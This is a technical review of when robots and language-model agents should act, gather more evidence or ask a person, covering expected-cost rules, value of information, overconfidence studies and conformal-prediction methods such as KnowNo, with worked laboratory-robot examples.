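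Handling an object carries more risk than moving a camera. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *EviSeek*, distinguish actions that change only the viewpoint from those that change the world so that the robot can learn from the result. A push, for example, can show whether an object is movable, but it may also shift the object by an uncertain distance (*I Won't Know Until I Try*, 2026), which may block a path the robot had already planned. The system described there detects such side effects and replans when they occur.

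Handling an object to identify it can cause harm that replanning can't undo, such as a spill. According to *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), earlier methods for learning about unknown objects do not explicitly consider whether the robot's interactions with them are safe. Picking up an object to identify it is reasonable if it must be either hairspray or disinfectant, but not if it might be a cracked bottle of acid. A robot should therefore handle an object only if doing so would be safe under every possibility it hasn't ruled out.

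### Stopping too soon

A model that is too confident may stop looking long before it has to. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested this with handwritten digits. Ten models saw each digit through a window covering about a twelfth of the picture, which they could move up to 36 steps before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized 88% of the digits when it saw the whole picture. With the window, it answered after an average of 5.7 steps and was right 37% of the time.

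A harder version placed two digits side by side and allowed 78 steps. In 323 of the 1,600 runs the researchers examined, the model named only one digit, and in 238 of those it had never seen any part of the other. The models often mistook the blank space beside the first digit for the end of the sequence, which resembles the fixed-view robots' mistake with the medicine outside the picture.

More looking did not always help. Claude Sonnet 5 took nearly 16 steps per digit and was right only 23% of the time. Many models failed to combine what they had seen. Claude Fable 5 identified 38% of single digits when it had to rely on its own written notes about earlier glimpses, and 81% when the researchers' code pasted the same glimpses into one picture. A harness can do this assembly for the model. Models also failed to correct early mistakes. In 15 of 17 cases where Gemini 3.7 Flash had recorded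 a wrong digit, it kept the error in its final answer.

*ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between models and people in simulated rooms. People looked for views that could prove them wrong, while models settled on an answer early and with high confidence, whatever the quality of the evidence. Choosing views well mattered more than seeing many, and 30 views along a random path often made the models' answers worse.

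One remedy is to have the agent list the observations that would settle the question before it starts looking. Li and colleagues' system does this, then plans how to get them. On 3,436 questions from ESI-Bench, an agent that stopped once it rated its own confidence at 0.80 had an accuracy of 45.6% with one model and 55.7% with another. Li and colleagues' system raised these to 52.7% and 59.3%, though both models got worse at comparing sizes and distances. The system can also move on from an item without finding evidence for it. A stricter harness could prevent the agent from committing to an answer while any item on the list lacks an observation, and have it ask a person about whatever it can't find.

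## How should an agent weigh acting against asking?

An agent can compare acting, looking again and asking by estimating the average loss from each, including losses from mistakes. The calculation is short, but the agent may not have the numbers for it or may get them badly wrong.

### The basic rule

Let *p* be the chance that the agent is wrong if it acts now, and *L* the loss if it is. Acting then costs *p* × *L* on average. Let *c* be the cost of asking a person, and *q* the chance that the person's answer is wrong. An agent that asks and follows the answer pays *c* every time and still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong. It should therefore act without asking when:

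*p* × *L* < *c* + *q* × *L*

Suppose the laboratory robot is 90% sure that the half-hidden label reads "water". A wrong pour means a loss of 100 and a question means a loss of 3, both measured in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes of work. The chemist gives a wrong answer 5% of the time.

| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pour now | 10% × 100 | 10 |
| Ask the chemist at the bench | 3 + 5% × 100 | 8 |
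| Look again for a cost of 1, which leaves a 4% chance of error, then act | 1 + 4% × 100 | 5 |
| Ask a person who sees only the robot's poor image and errs 10% of the time | 3 + 10% × 100 | 13 |

The robot should look again if it can, and otherwise ask the chemist. Asking someone who sees only the same poor image is worse than pouring, because it adds a loss of 3 and leaves the robot just as likely to make a mistake. The 5% and 10% are assumptions, since people's real error rates depend on their workload and on what they can see.

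Equivalently, asking is worthwhile when *p* − *q* is greater than *c* / *L*, so this robot should ask the chemist when its own chance of error is above 8%. This threshold falls as the stakes rise. If a wrong pour only made a mess, with a loss of 20, the expected loss would be 2 from pouring and 4 from asking. If it started a fire, with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss would be 100 from pouring and 53 from asking.

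The robot can do better still by asking only when the second look fails. Suppose the look reveals the whole label 92% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot with a 50% chance of error, so the overall chance of error is still 4%. If the robot asks the chemist only in the unclear cases, its expected loss is 1 + 8% × 8 = 1.64, compared with 5 if it always acts after looking.

### Where the rule comes from

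Part of the rule comes from pattern recognition, where a program sorts inputs such as images into classes. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for a program that can also decline to choose a class, an option called the reject option. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, Chow's model assigns a penalty to each mistake and to each time the program declines, and the program should decline when the expected penalty for a mistake is higher than the penalty for declining.

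For the robot, rejection means asking the chemist, which carries a total loss of 8. That includes 3 for the question itself and the risk that the chemist is wrong. A designer who counted only the 3 would have the robot ask too often, whenever its chance of error exceeded 3%.

The other part is the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the agent learns something before it acts. Ronald Howard set out this idea from decision theory in 1966. The chemist's answer cuts the expected loss from mistakes from 10 to 5, so it is worth 5. Asking uses up 3 of that, which leaves a gain of 2. The second look is worth 6 and uses up 1, which leaves a gain of 5. Even an answer that was always right would be worth only 10, so the robot should never ask a question about the label that uses up more than that.

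Information is worth nothing if it cannot change what the agent does, as with the robot that only has to photograph the bottle.

### Mistakes and questions vary in cost

When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, asking is a better choice than the basic rule suggests, because the rule counts every wrong answer as a wrong pour. If the chemist mistakes water for solvent, the robot only leaves the bottle closed. Suppose the bottle holds solvent 10% of the time and the chemist is wrong 5% of the time whatever it holds. A wrong answer then causes a wrong pour in 0.5% of cases and a needless refusal in 4.5%. If the loss is 3 for the question itself, 100 for a wrong pour and 5 for a needless refusal, the expected loss from asking is 3 + 0.5% × 100 + 4.5% × 5, or about 3.7, instead of the 8 given by the basic rule.

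The agent can also combine an answer with its own evidence. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies agents that remember their users' preferences, derives a version of the rule in which asking carries a fixed penalty and the answer may be wrong. An agent that uses both the answer and its own evidence makes at most as many errors as it would using only the better of the two, and sometimes fewer. *CAPTURE* notes that this mathematical result is not evidence of how accurate people's answers are.

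An agent has less reason to ask first if someone can easily correct its mistake. Suppose the software agent has a 10% chance of being wrong about the German cancellations, and an uncorrected error means a loss of 100. Reporting the number without a caveat has an expected loss of 10. Now suppose the agent adds a caveat that leads the manager to catch 80% of errors. If reading the caveat means a loss of 1 and each caught error a loss of 10, the expected loss is 1 + 10% × (20% × 100 + 80% × 10) = 3.8. Asking first would mean a loss of 8, using the same figures as in the chemist example. Adding the caveat is the better choice here, but it would not help the robot, because nobody can undo a pour.

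*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this distinction into an assistant called REVOIR. The assistant simulates the benefit of asking and of acting, and it treats a final action differently from one the user can still correct. REVOIR completed more tasks with fewer questions than agents that relied on prompting, fine-tuning or picking the most informative question.

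Whether to ask also depends on who else needs the person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several tasks that share one human. Searching further on one task leaves that person free to help with the others, and an agent can do other work while it waits for an answer. Suppose the laboratory robot's second look were less reliable and left an 8% chance of error, so that looking had a total cost of 9. The robot should ask a chemist who is free, at a total cost of 8, but look again if a queue raised the cost of a question from 3 to more than 4. During San Francisco's power failure, each new question from a Waymo car lengthened the wait for others, so asking caused more delay just as the cars were asking more often.

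### An agent that calculates the value of each question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models do this calculation during a conversation. At each turn, the agent works as follows:

1. The model gives a probability to each possibility, such as each disease a patient might have.
2. The agent calculates the expected score of the best action it could take now.
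3. The model proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the probabilities.
4. The value of a question is the expected score of the best action after the answer, minus the expected score of acting now. The agent then subtracts the cost of asking.
5. If any question has a positive net value, the agent asks the one with the highest. Otherwise, it acts.

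The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, on four tasks. The agent had to guess which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnose one of 15 diseases, predict which of three flights a user would prefer, or buy a product based on an incomplete request. Correctly guessing the animal scored 1 point, and a correct diagnosis scored 10.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when they judged it necessary, or asked until their stated confidence reached a set level. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the confidence level, and used the best in the comparison.

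In one example, the stakes changed when the value-of-information agent stopped asking questions. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it stopped after eight questions about an animal, at 55% confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent that waited for 90% confidence needed 17 questions to reach the same guess. In the medical case, the agent using the 90% rule stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation.

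Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined scores on the animal and medical tasks as the penalty for asking a question increased.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% confidence) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% confidence) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
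| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The largest gain, 1.36 points, came when the cost of asking was moderate, and the method lost at the two highest costs. If its probabilities are accurate, an agent that asks only when the net value is positive should do no worse on average than one that never asks. The loss at 0.20 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Its probabilities were in fact less accurate for diseases than for animals.

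The size of the gain is also uncertain. Another table in the paper, for the same model, tasks and penalty of 0.05 per question, gives 4.05 for the method and 3.79 for the best alternative, a lead of only 0.26. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01, asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40, slightly more than the method's 14.14. The method had a clearer advantage on the flight task, where it let GPT-4.1 earn the same reward with about 1.5 questions per user as with a fixed four.

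Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a confidence level for each task, though someone still has to set the penalties for a mistake and for a question. In the tests, every question carried the same penalty, but a fifth interruption in ten minutes probably annoys a person more than the first.

Some designs avoid putting numbers on losses. The essay *Knowing When to Ask* describes agents that classify goods in a customs tariff with 30,000 entries, choosing a branch at each level. The model rates every branch and the option of asking on the same scale, and it asks if that option rates highest. In tests with nine models, reliable answers raised accuracy on full 10-digit codes by up to 16.2 percentage points. Poorer answers cut accuracy by 18.8 points, yet the agents asked at nearly the same places. The essay presents this stability as a strength, but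 under the cost rule it is also a weakness, because fewer questions are worth asking when the answers are unreliable.

### What if the agent's confidence is wrong?

The rule can fail badly if the agent is overconfident. Suppose the laboratory robot reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time in such cases. It pours because it estimates an expected loss of 5 from pouring, compared with 8 from asking, but the true expected loss from pouring is 20.

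Gaps this large do occur. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 hard programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
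| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A designer with records of past successes and failures can correct an agent's estimates on average. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical rescaling almost removed the gap between estimates and results. But an agent also needs to know which solutions are doubtful, and rescaling does not help it identify them. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 at telling good solutions from bad ones. With estimates this uninformative, an agent that followed the cost rule would ask about nearly everything or nearly nothing.

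Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates and more than doubled the cost of a review. The instruction also seemed to help Claude and Gemini separate good solutions from bad, though the samples were too small to be sure. Watching for a drop in confidence during the work was less useful, because confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed.

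A single confidence score also doesn't show why an agent is uncertain. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report two numbers at each step: how confident they were in their next action, and how likely it was that the request lacked a critical detail. The agents asked only when the second number was high. On simulated household tasks, half of which lacked such a detail, they scored 73% higher than agents that reported one number on a combined measure of asking when necessary and not asking otherwise.

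The value of information explains why the split helps. If an action is simply difficult, the user's answer may not make it more likely to succeed, so asking has little value. An agent with unclear observations would need a third number for the chance that its evidence about the world is wrong, which neither of Matsnev's numbers isolates. The user's request for the German cancellations was complete, but the count was uncertain.

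### Unknown and irreversible harm

Often nobody knows exactly how large the loss from a mistake would be, but a rough estimate may be enough. With the chances of error and the loss from asking in the chemist example, the robot should ask if the loss from a wrong pour is more than 60, so the designer only has to judge whether it is. That judgment becomes hard when the loss is usually small but occasionally enormous, because the rare cases then determine the average and there are few records of them.

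Irreversible harm is a problem for the cost rule, which uses averages and so lets many small savings make up for an occasional large loss. That is reasonable for spilled water, but if a fire destroys the laboratory, there will be no later pours to make up for the loss. Small risks also accumulate. If each pour has a 1% chance of starting a fire, the chance of getting through 100 pours without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

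Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that chance. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these chances over all the steps. The aim is for the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking on a smaller and smaller share of steps.

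The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and picks the safe action in each at random. The agent can't use what it learns in one section to infer the safe action in another, so it has to guess in any section where it has not asked.

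For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, where it guesses wrong about half the time, or about 450,000 times. Even if each wrong guess has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of finishing without one.

Plaut and colleagues also proved a positive result for problems with more structure. Their agent keeps a set of candidate policies, or rules for choosing an action in each situation, and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's actions. It normally follows one of these policies, but first checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a close enough situation. If not, it asks, however strongly the policies favor the action. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning. As the run gets longer, the agent's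 extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also do their jobs well. They give the example of an agent with two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent cannot find out safely by trying, so it has to ask. The extended result shows that an agent can come close to its mentor's performance while asking less and less often, provided several assumptions hold:

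- A mentor always answers. The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be careless too.
- Similar situations call for similar actions. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a nearby situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn.
- The agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is.
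- The agent can observe its situation completely.

The last two assumptions exclude the hardest ambiguous observations. A bottle of water and a bottle of solvent behind the same rack produce the same picture, so the agent does not observe its situation completely. The count of 4,812 looks like any other count, so a test for unfamiliar inputs would probably miss it. The results support asking in situations the agent has never met, but they don't show how it could recognize a false observation that looks familiar.

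The rate of questions also falls slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions over *T* steps is proportional to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when *n* is 1 and about 534,000 when *n* is 10. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues accept that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and they suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

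A person can sometimes undo what the agent cannot. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to detect and avoid states they could not leave unaided, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. If an agent entered such a state anyway, it asked for help. This method reduces the supervision needed for training, but asking afterward is useful only if a person can still fix the problem.

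### When in a task should the agent ask?

An answer can become less useful as the agent works, because more of its actions rest on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 tasks that lacked a piece of information. The missing information was either part of the goal, such as which file format the user wanted, or an input, such as where to find the data.

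The researchers inserted the missing information as a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally took. The agents could not ask questions themselves. In other runs, they had full instructions from the start or never received the information. This design measures how much an answer helps at each point, regardless of whether the agent would have asked for it.

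Gulati and colleagues expected the value of an answer to fall as follows:

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Here *C*(*t*) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. If six of the first ten actions depended on it, the answer is worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. A goal affects almost every action, whereas an input affects only the steps that use the data, so an answer about a missing goal should lose value faster. The formula assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions. It also implies that the answer is worthless after the first action if that action depended on the missing information, so it is better as a rough guide than a strict limit.

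For two of the three benchmarks, the table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair. The numbers in brackets are counts of task and model combinations.

| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas (18) | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
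| Input, MCP-Atlas (28) | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro (21) | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro (24) | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

From these results, Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent should ask about a missing goal within the first 10% of the work, while a missing input can wait until about halfway. The evidence for the 10% limit comes from MCP-Atlas, where tasks took only 6 to 20 actions. Ten percent of that is the first or second action, so the advice amounts to settling the goal before starting.

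The samples are small. For a missing goal, the drop from 78% to 50% means 9 successes instead of 14 among 18 combinations, and several of those combinations share a task. The evidence that questions about inputs can wait is weaker still. On MCP-Atlas, the success rate was 36% when the answer came at the halfway point and 33% with no answer, a difference of less than one combination. The only cutoffs that passed a statistical test were at 30% of the work, for goals and constraints in tasks that fail without the missing information.

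Late answers were also more useful in code repair. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work still had a success rate of 71%, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it, probably because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. On the third benchmark, which simulates office work, it made no clear difference when agents learned the goal, but they rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

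When the models chose when to ask, they did not ask early. In 300 further office sessions, the agents could ask a simulated user, and the prompt stated that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task lacked some information, so the 52% alone does not show that GPT-5.2 asked too often, although Gulati and colleagues call it an over-clarifier.

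These experiments concern gaps in instructions, but the idea of commitment applies to observations too. An agent needs the answer before it takes the first action that depends on it and is hard to undo. The laboratory robot can fetch a funnel and clear the bench before it knows what the bottle holds, but it needs to know before it pours. If it asks the chemist as soon as it sees that another look won't identify the contents, it can do that other work while it waits. Asking earlier could waste the chemist's time, because the robot might have found the answer itself.

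## Can asking for help guarantee a chosen success rate?

The cost rule needs a figure for the loss from a mistake, and it can fail badly when the agent's confidence is wrong. Another approach lets the designer choose a success rate, such as 85%, and has the robot ask often enough to reach it, even if the model's confidence scores are inaccurate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off based on how well the model did on cases with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for robots that plan with a language model.

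The KnowNo system can guarantee a chosen success rate under three main assumptions: new situations resemble the earlier cases, the person answers correctly, and the robot's description of the scene is right. Ambiguous observations threaten the last assumption most directly.

### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

1. The designer collects example situations, each with a description of the scene, an instruction and the correct action. For each example, the language model lists four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
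2. The model picks an option, as in a multiple-choice test. The probability it gives each option serves as its confidence.
3. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means that the model gave the right action little confidence.
4. The program sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With *N* examples and an error allowance of *ε*, the cut-off is the score in position (*N* + 1) × (1 − *ε*), rounded up.
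5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cut-off. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

Suppose there are 19 examples and the designer allows errors in 20% of cases. The cutoff is then the 16th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 16. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. When its top two actions have confidences of 0.62 and 0.30, it keeps both and asks which to take. When they have confidences of 0.85 and 0.10, it keeps only the first and takes that action without asking.

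The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. In 16 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the correct action stays among the robot's options at least 16/20 = 80% of the time. The robot then either takes that action or offers it to a person, who picks it. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the model's confidence is, but a poor model usually leaves more options, so the robot asks more often.

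### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With only 19 examples, the true rate for one particular set can be much lower, and for 1% of sets it is below about 56%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter cut-off, which gives a 99% chance that the guarantee holds for the set they collected. By their formula, to guarantee 85% success with 400 examples, they must calibrate for about 89%. Labeling the examples took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several.

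Tasks with several steps need a different score. If each of three steps had an 80% guarantee and the errors were independent, the robot might complete only 0.8³, or 51%, of its tasks. Its early actions also affect what it sees later, so the steps are not independent examples. KnowNo therefore treats the whole task as one example and scores it using the step where the model has the least confidence in the correct action. If the correct actions have confidences of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the task's score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The robot uses the cut-off calculated from these task scores at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

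### How did KnowNo perform on real robots?

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps according to a simulated person's tastes. The model had information about only some of those tastes. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen put objects in a drawer or in waste bins. Some of its instructions were vague, and some had a dangerous reading, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

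The researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence reaches a chosen threshold. They tuned Simple Set to plan correctly as often as KnowNo so they could compare how much help each needed.

| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (75% target) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
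| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (85% target) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the baselines across all their experiments. In both tests in the table, the difference was 14 percentage points. The largest reductions came in simulation, with the most ambiguous instructions. Asking the model whether it was certain also worked well at some success levels, but the designer can't choose the level with that method.

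Even with KnowNo, the robots needed a lot of help. The arm asked at least one question in 92% of its sorting trials. When the researchers replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, which favored options D and E, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the system asked for help on 86% of tasks instead of 67%.

The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, so a robot that always asked about every option could meet any target. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) therefore also limits how often the robot may ask. If the model is bad at separating right actions from wrong ones, there may be no setting that satisfies both the success target and the limit on questions.

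The kitchen robot also completed only 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were correct and the target was 85%. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any action it chooses, so it doesn't cover failures in execution, such as a failed grasp.

### What if the person answers wrongly?

KnowNo assumes that the person picks the correct option whenever the robot offers it. The kitchen robot asked for help on about 67% of its tasks. If the person had answered 5% of those questions wrongly, the share of correct plans could have fallen by up to 3.4 points, from 87% to about 84%, just below the target.

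A designer can allow for such errors if their rate is known. If people answer at most 5% of questions wrongly, calibrating for 90% leaves a total failure rate of at most 10% + 5% = 15%, so an 85% guarantee still holds. But calibrating for 90% instead of 85% loosens the cut-off, which lets more options through, so the agent asks more questions.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) presents evidence that people can use such lists effectively, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still lack a deep understanding of conformal prediction as an aid to human decisions.

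*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) drops the assumption that help is perfect, because even expert operators may help at the wrong moment or choose the wrong strategy. It trains a robot on past data to predict when help will be useful, based on the surroundings, the robot's abilities and how much people's interventions have helped. In user studies with simulated and physical robots, the method improved performance and reduced the operators' workload.

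### A misread scene may produce no question

KnowNo's language model works from a text description of the scene, which may come from an object detector. Suppose the laboratory robot's detector describes the half-hidden bottle as "a bottle of water". The language model gives pouring a confidence of 0.95, and only that action passes the cut-off. The robot pours without asking for help, because the description removed the ambiguity before the program measured any uncertainty. Ren and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it relies on this description and assumes that actions succeed.

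Adding the detector's mistakes to the calibration examples does not necessarily make the robot ask for help when it misreads a scene. Suppose the correct action in a misread scene gets a confidence of only 0.03, and so a score of 0.97. If three of the 19 examples are misread, they have the three highest scores, and the 16th smallest score still comes from a correctly read scene. If that score is 0.80, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.20, so it still pours from the misread bottle without asking. These failures count toward the 20% that the target success rate allows.

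If four of the 19 examples are misread, the 16th smallest score is 0.97. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.03 and asks about nearly everything. The guarantee holds with either three or four misread examples, but the robot can't tell which scenes it has misread. Likewise, a database that ignores the country filter in 5% of queries could mislead a software agent every time it does so without breaking a 90% guarantee.

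*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) suggests that reading the scene is often the hard part of diagnosing why a robot failed. The models it tested named the correct cause 90% to 100% of the time when they were given the relevant fact about the scene as a sentence of text.

The same experiments cast doubt on multiple-choice confidence, which KnowNo relies on. One option was that the cause could not be determined. A Qwen model chose it for every failed grasp in the original format, but for only 3% to 6% of them when the researchers changed the option's wording and position. When this option came first, the model picked the second option in 33 of 35 cases. Calibration can preserve the success rate despite such a bias, but the order of the options may then affect when the robot asks for help more than its uncertainty does.

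### Calibrating perception as well as planning

One remedy is to calibrate the robot's estimates of what is in the scene. Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* for a simulated vehicle that had to stay 4 meters from people but only 0.5 meters from trees. The vehicle's software divides the map into squares and estimates whether each holds a person, a tree, a car, a truck or nothing.

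The researchers calibrated these estimates on 50 environments with known contents, scoring each environment by the worst mapping error along ten sample routes. In a new environment, the vehicle keeps every label that passes the cut-off for a square and treats the square as whichever of those labels requires the most distance. In one case, trees partly hid a person. The most likely label was "tree", but "person" also passed the cut-off, so the vehicle kept its distance.

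With a 90% target, the vehicle completed 96.7% of its missions in 61 test environments. A planner that trusted the most likely label completed 65.6%, and one that used the map's own probabilities without adjusting them completed 76.7%. The safer routes were longer, averaging 72 meters compared with 49 for the planner that trusted the most likely label. When the vehicle finds no safe route, it explores to narrow down the labels instead of asking a person. The researchers also ran the method on a real robot but reported only the length of its routes.

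The guarantee for missions does not cover sensor faults. If a sensor misses an object entirely, the map shows free space there, and the software has no uncertain label to keep. This is a physical example of the same problem as the count of 4,812.

Two other systems use calibrated perception to decide when to ask questions. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a robot's guess about which room it is in, and the robot asks for help when several rooms remain possible. Zhang and colleagues' robot, which judged doubtful objects by the model's record on similar cases, can apply a conformal cut-off to those estimates. It then asks about each remaining object until it finds the right one.

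Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, score perception and planning separately for a driving system. If the perception score is below 0.7, the system looks again by turning the camera, switching to another one or waiting briefly. It does not carry out a plan whose score is too low. In 50 real driving scenes, four plans broke a safety rule, and all four had low scores, so blocking low-scoring plans cut violations from 8% to 0%. With so few scenes, the true rate could still be several percent.

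A robot may also see clearly but lack the skill for a task, and then a better description won't help. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, calibrated a robot arm's control program together with the model that checks its plans:

1. The control program proposes ten possible movements, and a second program predicts what each would lead to.
2. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, and another model compares them with the instruction. Its options include "none of the above".
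3. If one outcome passes the cut-off, the arm acts. If several options pass, it asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take the controls, and it learns from the correction.

The researchers tested the arm on putting a cup in one of two bins and fitting a table leg into one of two holes. With ambiguous instructions, asking questions raised the success rate by 15% over an uncalibrated version, and learning from corrections added another 15%. On the cup task, a person intervened in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will. With only 20 trials for each kind of instruction, a 15-point change would be three trials. The guarantee also holds only if the written descriptions match the predicted outcomes, so a misdescribed outcome could still lead to a confident mistake.

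### What if conditions change?

Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't cover situations unlike the calibration examples, but small changes weaken it only by a limited amount. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves for its own setting that if no event's probability changes by more than *ρ* between the old and new conditions, the guaranteed rate falls by at most *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.10, an 85% guarantee becomes a 75% guarantee.

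Designers can plan for a shift if they know how large it could be. A designer who expects *ρ* to be at most 0.10 can calibrate for 95% to keep an 85% guarantee. If *ρ* could be 0.15, the designer would have to calibrate for 100%, and the robot would keep every option. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses a related method and also finds that it works only for certain combinations of shift, error allowance and number of examples. It is harder to plan when nobody knows how large the shift is, which may be the case.

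Sundarsingh and colleagues tested their vehicle without recalibrating it after they varied the number and position of the trees and replaced midday light with dawn or dusk. The share of environments in which the vehicle kept every correct label fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, below the 90% target. It still completed 93.4% of its missions, since a wrong label does not always affect the route. Changing the trees did more harm than changing the light, which suggests that the most visible change isn't always the most harmful.

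Moving from simulation to the real world also changes the conditions. In *CPNav*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calibrated a robot in 500 simulated searches for household objects, then tested it in two real apartments. The robot scores possible directions from its camera images and turns back when none passes the cut-off. It found the object in 20 of 24 trials, compared with 16 of 24 for an uncalibrated version. But the guarantee was for only 55% success, so the robot's 83% success rate is a weak test of whether the guarantee holds outside simulation.

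### Does the guarantee account for harm?

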